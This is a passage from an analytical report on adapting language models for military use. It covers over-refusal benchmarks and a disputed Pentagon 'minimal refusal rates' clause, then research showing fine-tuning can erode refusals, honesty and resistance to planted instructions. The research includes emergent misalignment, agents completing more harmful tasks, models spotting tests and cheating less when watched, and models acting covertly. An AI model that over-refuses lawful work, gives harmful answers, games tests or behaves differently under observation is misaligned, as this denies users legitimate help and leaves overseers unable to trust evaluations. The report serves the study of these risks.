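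| Model | Veterans' questions: refused | Veterans' questions: answered | AI-written variations: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 46.6% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6% | 58.1% | 27.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3% | 16.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% | 80.5% |
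| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 98.2% | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 97.0% | 3.0% | 78.5% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 96.7% | 3.0% | 77.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 33.8% | 63.7% | 13.2% |

The remaining replies were evasions, blanks or statements that the model lacked the information. Nearly 13% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were blank, which the researchers attributed to filters outside the model. A supplier can remove such filters for a military customer much more easily than it can change the model's weights.

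FitzGerald and colleagues consider all 221 questions legitimate, so they would count all of these refusals as over-refusals. But the veterans deliberately picked questions that models were likely to refuse, and a staff officer's ordinary work would produce far fewer refusals. The rates also depend heavily on the wording, as every model refused fewer of the AI-written variations than of the originals. Grok 4.1 Fast also refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering.

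More seriously, the benchmark contains no requests that a model ought to refuse, so a model that answered everything, including a request to plan the killing of prisoners, would get a perfect score. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy either. Their software looked for phrases such as "I can't" and passed only replies containing them to another model for judgement, so an evasive reply without such a phrase counted as an answer.

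EdgeRunner sells military models and benefits from the finding that civilian ones refuse too much. It keeps the veterans' questions private, although US military staff can ask to audit them. To its credit, it published a result that reflects badly on its own product. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Military knowledge does not cure refusals

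EdgeRunner 20B is a version of gpt-oss-20b that EdgeRunner fine-tuned on its 1.6 million military records. The refusal rate barely changed, falling from 97.0% to 96.7%, a difference of less than one question in 221. EdgeRunner Medium refused much less, but it has a different base model, Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers did not publish a result for that base, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from EdgeRunner's training.

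Developers therefore have to target refusals directly to reduce them. When FitzGerald and colleagues altered the weights of EdgeRunner 20B to do this, the share of the veterans' questions it answered rose from 3% to 69.5%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Raising the share to 93% lowered those scores by 14%. That loss would outweigh the benefit for a medic or a mechanic, who seldom asks anything a civilian model would refuse.

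The researchers conclude that military models should have their own later stages of training, without the examples that teach a model to refuse military questions. They would keep other safety behaviour, such as protecting personal information. The distinction is sensible, but the approach will work only if training can remove one kind of refusal without weakening the rest.

### What suppliers disclose about their military versions

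EdgeRunner has published more than its larger competitors about how it adapted a model and how well the adapted model works. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with OpenAI's GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5 in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly more in two. The researchers counted the other seven as ties.

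EdgeRunner describes these results as parity with GPT-5, which is generous. The cyber operations set had only 142 questions, too few to detect anything but a large difference. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on that set, and the result still counted as a tie. On battlefield medicine at high effort, it made about 70% more errors. Language models helped write three of the four test sets, using an adapted version of the process that produced the training data. This may have favoured EdgeRunner's model, although army officers checked the questions and the company removed close duplicates. EdgeRunner withholds the questions and the absolute scores, so outsiders know how the two models compare but not how often either was wrong.

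Even with these reservations, the result is notable for a model small enough to run on a powerful laptop with no network connection. GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world when the researchers tested it in 2025.

In a short published list of changes, Anthropic says its Claude Gov models refuse less when handling classified information and better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. The change in refusals may have little to do with violence. A civilian model might reasonably treat a document marked "secret" as a leak and decline to summarise it, which would make it useless to an analyst whose documents all carry that marking. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that the models can work in top secret environments. Anthropic's list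 does not include the training methods or the amount of data used.

The Pentagon announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model's weights or only the product around them. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want the platform's models used for combat. A model used mostly for paperwork has little need for military fine-tuning.

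Refusals matter more on the classified networks, where OpenAI says it is "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". But OpenAI could train a model to refuse fewer military questions and still regard its safeguards as intact. Even less is known about Google's and xAI's versions. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but it is unclear what the tuning changed.

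### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in version P00003 of OpenAI's prototype agreement. OpenAI and the government signed a separate form on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI. Within hours, the same lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

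OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the company had never agreed to the wording and that the Pentagon had removed it from an early draft. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested to The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss later said that the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI, according to *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

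The signed form and the lawyer's first answer are evidence that OpenAI accepted the clause. But both accounts could be honest if the Pentagon used the number P00003 for both a draft and the final version, then released the wrong one. Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's, because it would also be true if OpenAI had once signed the wording and a later amendment had removed it. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed text.

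The Pentagon had a practical reason to raise refusals with OpenAI in particular. GPT 5.2, one of the company's newest models at the time, refused 95% of the veterans' questions, while xAI's Grok 4 refused 45%. Those figures are for the public versions of the models, but a Pentagon team trying both could easily have noticed the difference.

"Minimal refusal rates" would have been hard to enforce as a contract term, at least in the unredacted part of the document, with no number or test specified. Taken literally, the phrase also covers unlawful requests, such as an order to plan the shelling of a refugee camp, where a refusal would help the armed forces obey their own rules. A better clause would set a maximum refusal rate for an agreed set of lawful questions and a minimum for an agreed set of unlawful ones.

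## Which safety properties survive fine-tuning?

A military that trains a model to refuse less wants to leave its other behaviours unchanged. For example, an officer might ask a model trained this way to rank forty buildings for air strikes. The model should still be honest, which includes reporting that it could not identify nine of the buildings. Its confidence should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the identifications it rates as 80% certain are right. It should follow the proper chain of instruction, so that a standing order never to list hospitals overrides anything the officer types. It should ignore planted instructions, such as a line the enemy has hidden in a captured document telling the model to leave out one building. If it can use tools, it should also show restraint and not send the list to an artillery unit before someone approves it.

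Refusal is the only safety property that armed forces are known to reduce on purpose, and they have reason to keep refusals of unlawful requests. They need the other safety properties more than most civilian customers do. For example, an intelligence analyst's model processes a lot of text written by people who want to mislead the analyst.

Researchers have run many experiments on whether refusals survive fine-tuning but far fewer on other safety properties. Nearly all of these experiments use civilian models.

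### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions based on the two companies' usage policies, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second ordinary dataset, Dolly, had a similar effect.

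After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model could keep refusing some kinds of request while losing its refusals of others. Malware, fraud and political campaigning were among the weakest categories in every such run. Deliberately harmful data did far more damage, and just ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. A small dataset that stressed obedience but contained nothing harmful did almost as much damage. This should worry armed forces, which might well train models to obey promptly.

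These models are old, and newer results are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. On average, only the smallest model became less safe. Both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became safer. Safety usually fell during the first one or two passes through the data and recovered later.

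*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that an unchanged average safety score can hide a serious loss of safety on some requests. If fine-tuning makes a model slightly more likely to refuse 950 harmful requests and much less likely to refuse 50 others, its average may not change. For a military, those 50 might be requests to plan attacks on protected sites.

The starting model seems to matter a great deal. EdgeRunner's military training barely changed its model's refusal rate, so refusals can survive extensive professional training, at least for the lawful questions in that test.

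Whether a model stays safe also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 100 harmless examples that their method ranked as most damaging to safety. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. An army could in principle screen its training data for such examples, but ordinary toxicity filters are poor at finding them because the text looks innocent.

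### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model generates one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. An answer that starts with an apology and "I cannot" will nearly always continue as a refusal, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary writing. A developer can therefore make a model much safer by changing little more than how its answers begin.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had done roughly this. They started with a version of Llama-2 that had received no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions. When they began each answer for it with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. They then compared the untrained model with the safety-trained one, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. Their measure of the difference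 was the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the safety-trained model's probability that the next token is w, q(w) is the same probability for the model without safety training, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token. It was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how the answer begins.

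Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the opening tokens of the model's answers more than the later ones. In one run, six weight updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

If the opening tokens are the weak point, protecting them should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the training signal for each token by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log (original probability / new probability)

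At the start of fine-tuning the two probabilities are equal, so Δ is 0, w is 1 and training proceeds as normal. If training later makes a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model, Δ falls to about −2.3. If that token is among the second to fifth, where the researchers set β to 2, its weight is about 0.02 and training on it almost stops. If it comes later, where they set β to 0.1, its weight is about 0.89 and the model keeps learning its new task from it.

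Ordinary training to summarise chats raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the protection, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The protection reduced performance more in school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it. It made little difference to the safety of Google's Gemma model, because training on the same chat data without it raised the rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

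Developers can also extend safety training to later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that, averaged over three models, suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. Qi and colleagues found that a model with deeper safety training lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, although fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove much of that safety.

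Shallow refusals might let a military change the opening of a model's answers and leave the rest of the model alone. The one public military result gives this limited support. When FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B to answer most of the veterans' questions, its score on school mathematics did not fall, but its score on TruthfulQA fell by 13%. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a lower score means more false answers, which would matter to an intelligence officer even if they are not lies.

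### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data. This is more disturbing than a drop in refusals, because a model that refuses less can still be reliable in everything else it does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers about harming people and taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o did not behave this way when it was fine-tuned on secure code instead.

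In a large replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and separately trained each on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 sentences, and another AI model scored the completions. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun.

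GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 open-weight models, three did so in one of two runs, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters. If size is the reason, the models that armies run on laptops are at less risk than the large ones on classified networks. But the sample included so few large models that the 200-billion threshold is little more than a guess.

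Even a badly affected model mostly behaves normally. Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, so a short conversation with such a model might reveal nothing wrong.

Later work disagrees about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites studies that found it across model families and sizes, and even with a single rank-1 adapter, which has only 16,384 trainable numbers for the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix described earlier. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. These results suggest that emergent misalignment is real but hard to predict from the model and the subject of the training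 data.

#### Honesty can fail separately

Schreiber and Goldstein found significant losses on TruthfulQA in 13 combinations of model and run, but losses on their general alignment test in only seven. Five of the 15 affected combinations showed both. A military that tested only for violent or power-seeking answers could therefore miss that a model had become less truthful.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides more direct evidence on honesty. After the researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, its score on MASK, an honesty test, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

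Calibration is harder to assess, because the main fine-tuning experiments counted refusals, harmful answers or false answers and didn't measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Military training could plausibly damage calibration. Scale AI gave Defense Llama the tone of an intelligence report, and a model could learn that tone without learning when "highly likely" is justified. An officer who reads the phrase on a ranked list of buildings will probably take it as a judgement about the evidence.

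### Why would bad code change other answers?

One explanation is that the model's original training taught it to imitate many kinds of writer, including careless and malicious ones. If fine-tuning then rewards bad advice, the easiest adjustment may be to strengthen whatever inside the model corresponds to a bad adviser, which would also make the model answer like one on other subjects.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this account. Researchers trained some copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in several fields and others on correct advice in the same fields. Only the wrong advice led to broad misalignment. When they mixed the two, the result depended on the share of wrong answers. The effect also appeared in "helpful-only" models, which have not learned to refuse, so a loss of refusals does not fully explain it.

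Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already present in a model. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question before narrow training, and from this they could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward.

Schreiber and Goldstein instead emphasize that fine-tuning seems to erode earlier training, since the models in their study that started out best aligned lost the most alignment. They concede that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion is compatible with the explanation based on bad characters, because a developer's alignment training may be what suppresses those characters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* leaves open why narrow training has such broad effects.

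The reason a model loses its safety properties determines which precautions an army needs. If refusals disappear because training disturbs the first few words of the model's replies, nearly any data can remove them, but engineers can protect those words. If misalignment spreads because of what the training examples imply about the speaker, the army has to worry about their quality and apparent purpose.

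### Instructions, planted text and restraint

Cyber security is one of the civilian professions closest to military work. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on cyber security data scored up to 92.5% on a test of professional knowledge. They also became more vulnerable to planted instructions and more likely to disclose sensitive information, which would be serious faults in an intelligence system. But the training data were "pseudo-malicious", so they probably weakened the models' safety more than maintenance manuals would.

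Training can also strengthen safety properties. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini which instruction to follow when two conflict. The model also became better at resisting instructions planted in the output of its tools. A military could add the same kind of training, but it would have to check that the improvement lasts after later fine-tuning for other purposes.

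The evidence on restraint comes mostly from agents. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on harmless tasks, such as using websites and writing programs, and then gave them harmful ones. All five completed more of the harmful tasks than before:

| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
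|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, websites | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, websites | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programs | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, programs | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Part of this increase reflects greater skill rather than a loss of safety. The Qwen model refused harmful web tasks more often after training but still completed four times as many, presumably because it had previously failed at them. For Llama and Gemini, the collapse in refusals suggests a loss of safety as well. Victims are harmed either way, but engineers need to distinguish the two causes because a more skilful agent needs tighter permissions even if it is just as likely to refuse harmful requests.

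These tests also measure only part of what a commander means by restraint. In each case a person asked for the harmful task, so the results are at best an indirect measure of whether an agent will exceed its orders without anyone asking it to.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether removing harmful actions from training data prevents misalignment. The researchers told a language model to behave badly while it generated records of an agent at work, then removed the harmful actions and trained other models on the rest. The trained agents were still misaligned. When the researchers didn't tell the first model to behave badly, the result still depended on which model had written the data.

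That finding is relevant to military models because companies such as EdgeRunner use language models to write training examples. A reviewer who checks each example for errors might miss a tendency spread thinly across all of them. The same researchers found that scores on TruthfulQA and several other safety tests fell by similar amounts in all their fine-tuned models, including those trained on harmless data. But those models differed widely in how much they misbehaved as agents, so a question-and-answer test is a poor guide to how an agent will act.

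### Can developers make safety last?

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of good refusals into the new training data. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusal examples added to the dataset, the rate rose to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it rose to 22.1%. In both cases, the remedy prevented less than 40% of the increase.

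Stopping training sooner can prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere. The researchers avoided the misalignment by choosing an earlier copy, which kept an average of 93% of the new skill. GPT-4o's customers cannot save such copies, so the researchers trained that model more gently instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

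Early stopping worked less well when the training data were closely related to the harm that the test measured. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. Military data about killing are also closely related to test questions about harm, though correct advice about lawful attacks may not have the same effect.

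Early stopping may also make it harder to preserve refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety scores were worst early in training and better later. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so neither gives a general rule for when to stop. An army would have to save several versions of the model during training and test each one for every property it cares about.

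Some remedies may hide a problem without removing it. OpenAI's persona study reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers in the training data, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but particular prompts still triggered them, including some that were entirely harmless. A military model might therefore pass its tests but misbehave when given a message in the format used in real operations.

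Integrators can also add protection outside the weights. Hahm and colleagues used an automated search to find short phrases that, placed at the start of an agent's reply, made it refuse harmful tasks but still do ordinary ones. On web tasks, refusals rose by an average of 68.3%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8%. Whoever controls the software around the model can remove these phrases as easily as add them.

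#### Leaving knowledge out

The most durable results come from leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. The filtered models performed about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

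The researchers acknowledge that a state could run far more than 10,000 fine-tuning steps, although it would need good data as well as computing power. The protection also failed when they gave the model the missing information in its prompt. This is a large gap in military use, where letting a model search a document library is a common way to adapt it.

Filtering training data works only for knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. Facts about dangerous viruses appear in a small share of documents, but the general skill of ranking things, which targeting also uses, is spread across many more. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot remove general tendencies, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show them without knowing precise facts.

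Better original training does not seem to protect good tendencies either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different text about AI before any fine-tuning. One model, trained on more text about well-behaved AI, was much less misaligned at first. But all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

### What carries over to military models?

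Fine-tuning must affect military models through the same basic mechanism as civilian ones, because both use the same kind of weights and the same training methods. A military developer cannot assume that a civilian model's good safety scores still apply after fine-tuning, even if every new example is harmless. Different safety properties will probably change by different amounts, as they did in nearly every study that measured more than one.

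It is much less certain that making a model refuse less will make it dishonest or dangerous in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce refusals could accidentally produce a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their experiments trained models on flawed code and reckless medical advice, which teach a model to harm the person it is supposed to help, and did not test training to reduce refusals. A lawful answer to a bomb-disposal officer helps that person, and OpenAI's researchers found that training on correct advice did not cause misalignment to spread.

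The stated purpose of the training data may matter as well. Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment did not appear when the requests in the data said the insecure code was for a security class. A related technique, inoculation prompting, changes the training data to make the model less likely to learn an unwanted behaviour as a general habit. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, though suitable prompts could still bring the behaviour back. By analogy, military examples that state who is asking, under what authority and for what lawful purpose should be safer to train on than bare questions about killing people. No one appears to have tested this with military data.

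Explaining a request's purpose to the model has limits in this setting. An integrator's software may remove the explanation, and a model that has learned to help whenever a request mentions lawful authority will also help an intruder who types the same words. Military data can also contain legitimate deception, such as plans to mislead an enemy about where an attack will come. A model has to learn to write those plans without learning to mislead the staff who use it. It is unclear from the published experiments how well current models would do this.

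Who does the training probably matters too. Anthropic can train Claude Gov with its own safety data and repeat its alignment work afterwards. An integrator or an army using an open-weight model usually has only the finished weights, as did the researchers in most of these experiments. The academic results are therefore a better guide to products like Defense Llama than to a supplier's own military version. Even for those products the results are an imperfect guide, because most of the models tested were small or date from 2025 or earlier.

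No public study seems to have compared a model fine-tuned on lawful military data with the original model on honesty, resistance to planted instructions and restraint. Nor does any seem to have tested whether a model can learn to answer lawful military questions while still refusing unlawful ones. Suppliers and armed forces may have done both kinds of study in secret. The confidence ratings below are judgements about how far the public results apply to military models.

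| Property | What a military wants | Evidence from fine-tuning | Confidence that it applies to military models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Fewer refusals of lawful requests, none lost for unlawful ones | Harmless training often weakened refusals, but some models barely changed | High that refusals can weaken; low for predicting how much |
| Honesty | At least as much as in the civilian model | Truthfulness fell in many models, and in one military model after its developer reduced refusals | Moderate |
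| Calibrated confidence | More than in the civilian model | The main experiments measured other things | Very low |
| Obedience to the proper chain of instruction | More, with military orders in the right order | Targeted training strengthened it; the effect of unrelated training is unclear | Low |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Much more, because enemies write some of the input | Cyber security training weakened it; targeted training strengthened it | Moderate that it can change either way |
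| Restraint from unapproved action | Much more, especially in agents | Agents completed more harmful tasks after harmless training, partly because they had become more skilful | Low to moderate |

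## Can tests before deployment show what was lost?

An army can look for damage from fine-tuning by comparing the original and adapted models' answers to the same tests. Large losses are easy to find. If the original refused nearly every request to plan an attack on a hospital and the adapted model agrees to half of them, thirty such requests will reveal the change. Rare errors are much harder to find, and they matter when a headquarters uses a model thousands of times a day.

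### What to test again

A supplier's published safety results are for its civilian product, which combines a particular set of weights with particular filters. A military version usually has different weights, different filters, or both.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how filters can mask a weakness in a model's weights. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several configurations of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. The model always refused requests about evading biological screening when OpenAI's full safeguards were on, but an early version with the external classifiers off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A customer with a sealed copy of the early version, without the classifiers, would have had almost none of the protection that the full product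 showed in tests.

Anthropic also sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos is for approved organisations. A test of Fable measures the model and its safeguards together, so a buyer who gets only the weights needs a test of the weights.

After fine-tuning, an army should repeat its tests for every safety property it cares about. New instructions, tools and documents can also change a model's answers. For this reason, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recommends rigorous independent testing of each configured system. Testing every agent this way would be impractical on GenAI.mil, where staff have set up hundreds of thousands of them. A workable compromise would be to run full tests on agents that affect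 operations and a short automatic check on the rest.

The Pentagon's manual on testing AI, DoDM 5000.101, divides the work into tests of the model, the system built around it, and that system in operational use. It also requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). This is a good rule, but EdgeRunner's comparison with GPT-5 might not have met it.

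### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose an adapted model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate the result still allows | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
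|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. A rate of 1,000 bad answers in a million may be acceptable for a chatbot that drafts memos, but probably not for a model that ranks buildings for air strikes.

Existing military test sets are small by this standard. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found "critical gaps". Even a model that answered every prompt correctly could still have a failure rate of almost 0.6%, or about one wrong answer in 170.

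The formula also holds only for independent tests. If an army writes 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, it has 3,000 prompts, but a model that handles one wording of a scenario correctly will often handle the others correctly too. In the worst case, the army has run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers but avoided this mistake by treating each of their 151 scenarios as one unit in the statistics.

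Measuring what a model lost in adaptation takes more testing than measuring one model's performance. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions and the adapted one to 2%. By the standard sample-size formula, an army would have to ask each model about 2,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 for each. If fine-tuning doubled the rate of a rare, serious error, a test with several thousand questions would probably miss it.

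Testers can find more faults for the same effort by looking where they expect failures, for instance by giving the model ambiguous orders or contradictory reports. But these questions aren't a random sample of the model's work, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply and the testers can't convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Inputs from the field

Even a random sample of last year's requests may differ from what the model will face in a war, where reports arrive late or garbled, sensors fail, and the enemy writes some of the text the model reads. *WARBENCH* (2026) describes a benchmark built from records of real conflicts, in which two legal experts annotated each scenario. In its tests, realistic deployment constraints severely impaired the models' basic tactical decisions, and open-source models reasoned much worse about complex terrain and very unequal forces.

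Testers can try many planted instructions on a model, but an enemy can invent new ones after the tests are over. Courtney points out that neither the Pentagon's manual nor the defence act for fiscal year 2026 makes deliberate attack by friendly testers a formal stage of model testing. A system could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy to fool.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use, and models have become good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The leading closed models also scored well above chance.

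Suppliers' system cards, which describe their tests of new models, report signs that a model recognises it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one alignment test, about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts included a statement that it might be in a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a broader measure that draws on the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives little idea of how those choices changed, or by how much. The complaint is fair because a buyer needs to know whether the model behaved better in the test than it would have in real use.

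One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line at the start saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls the result very tentative.

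Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the models' answers little or not at all. The size of the effect probably varies by model, so an army can't assume that a reassuring result for one model applies to another.

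Some professional testers have lost confidence in their own results. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

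Retraining a model until it passes can make the tests less reliable. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that when OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, they acted covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. An army that kept fine-tuning a model against the same questions could unknowingly raise its scores in the same way.

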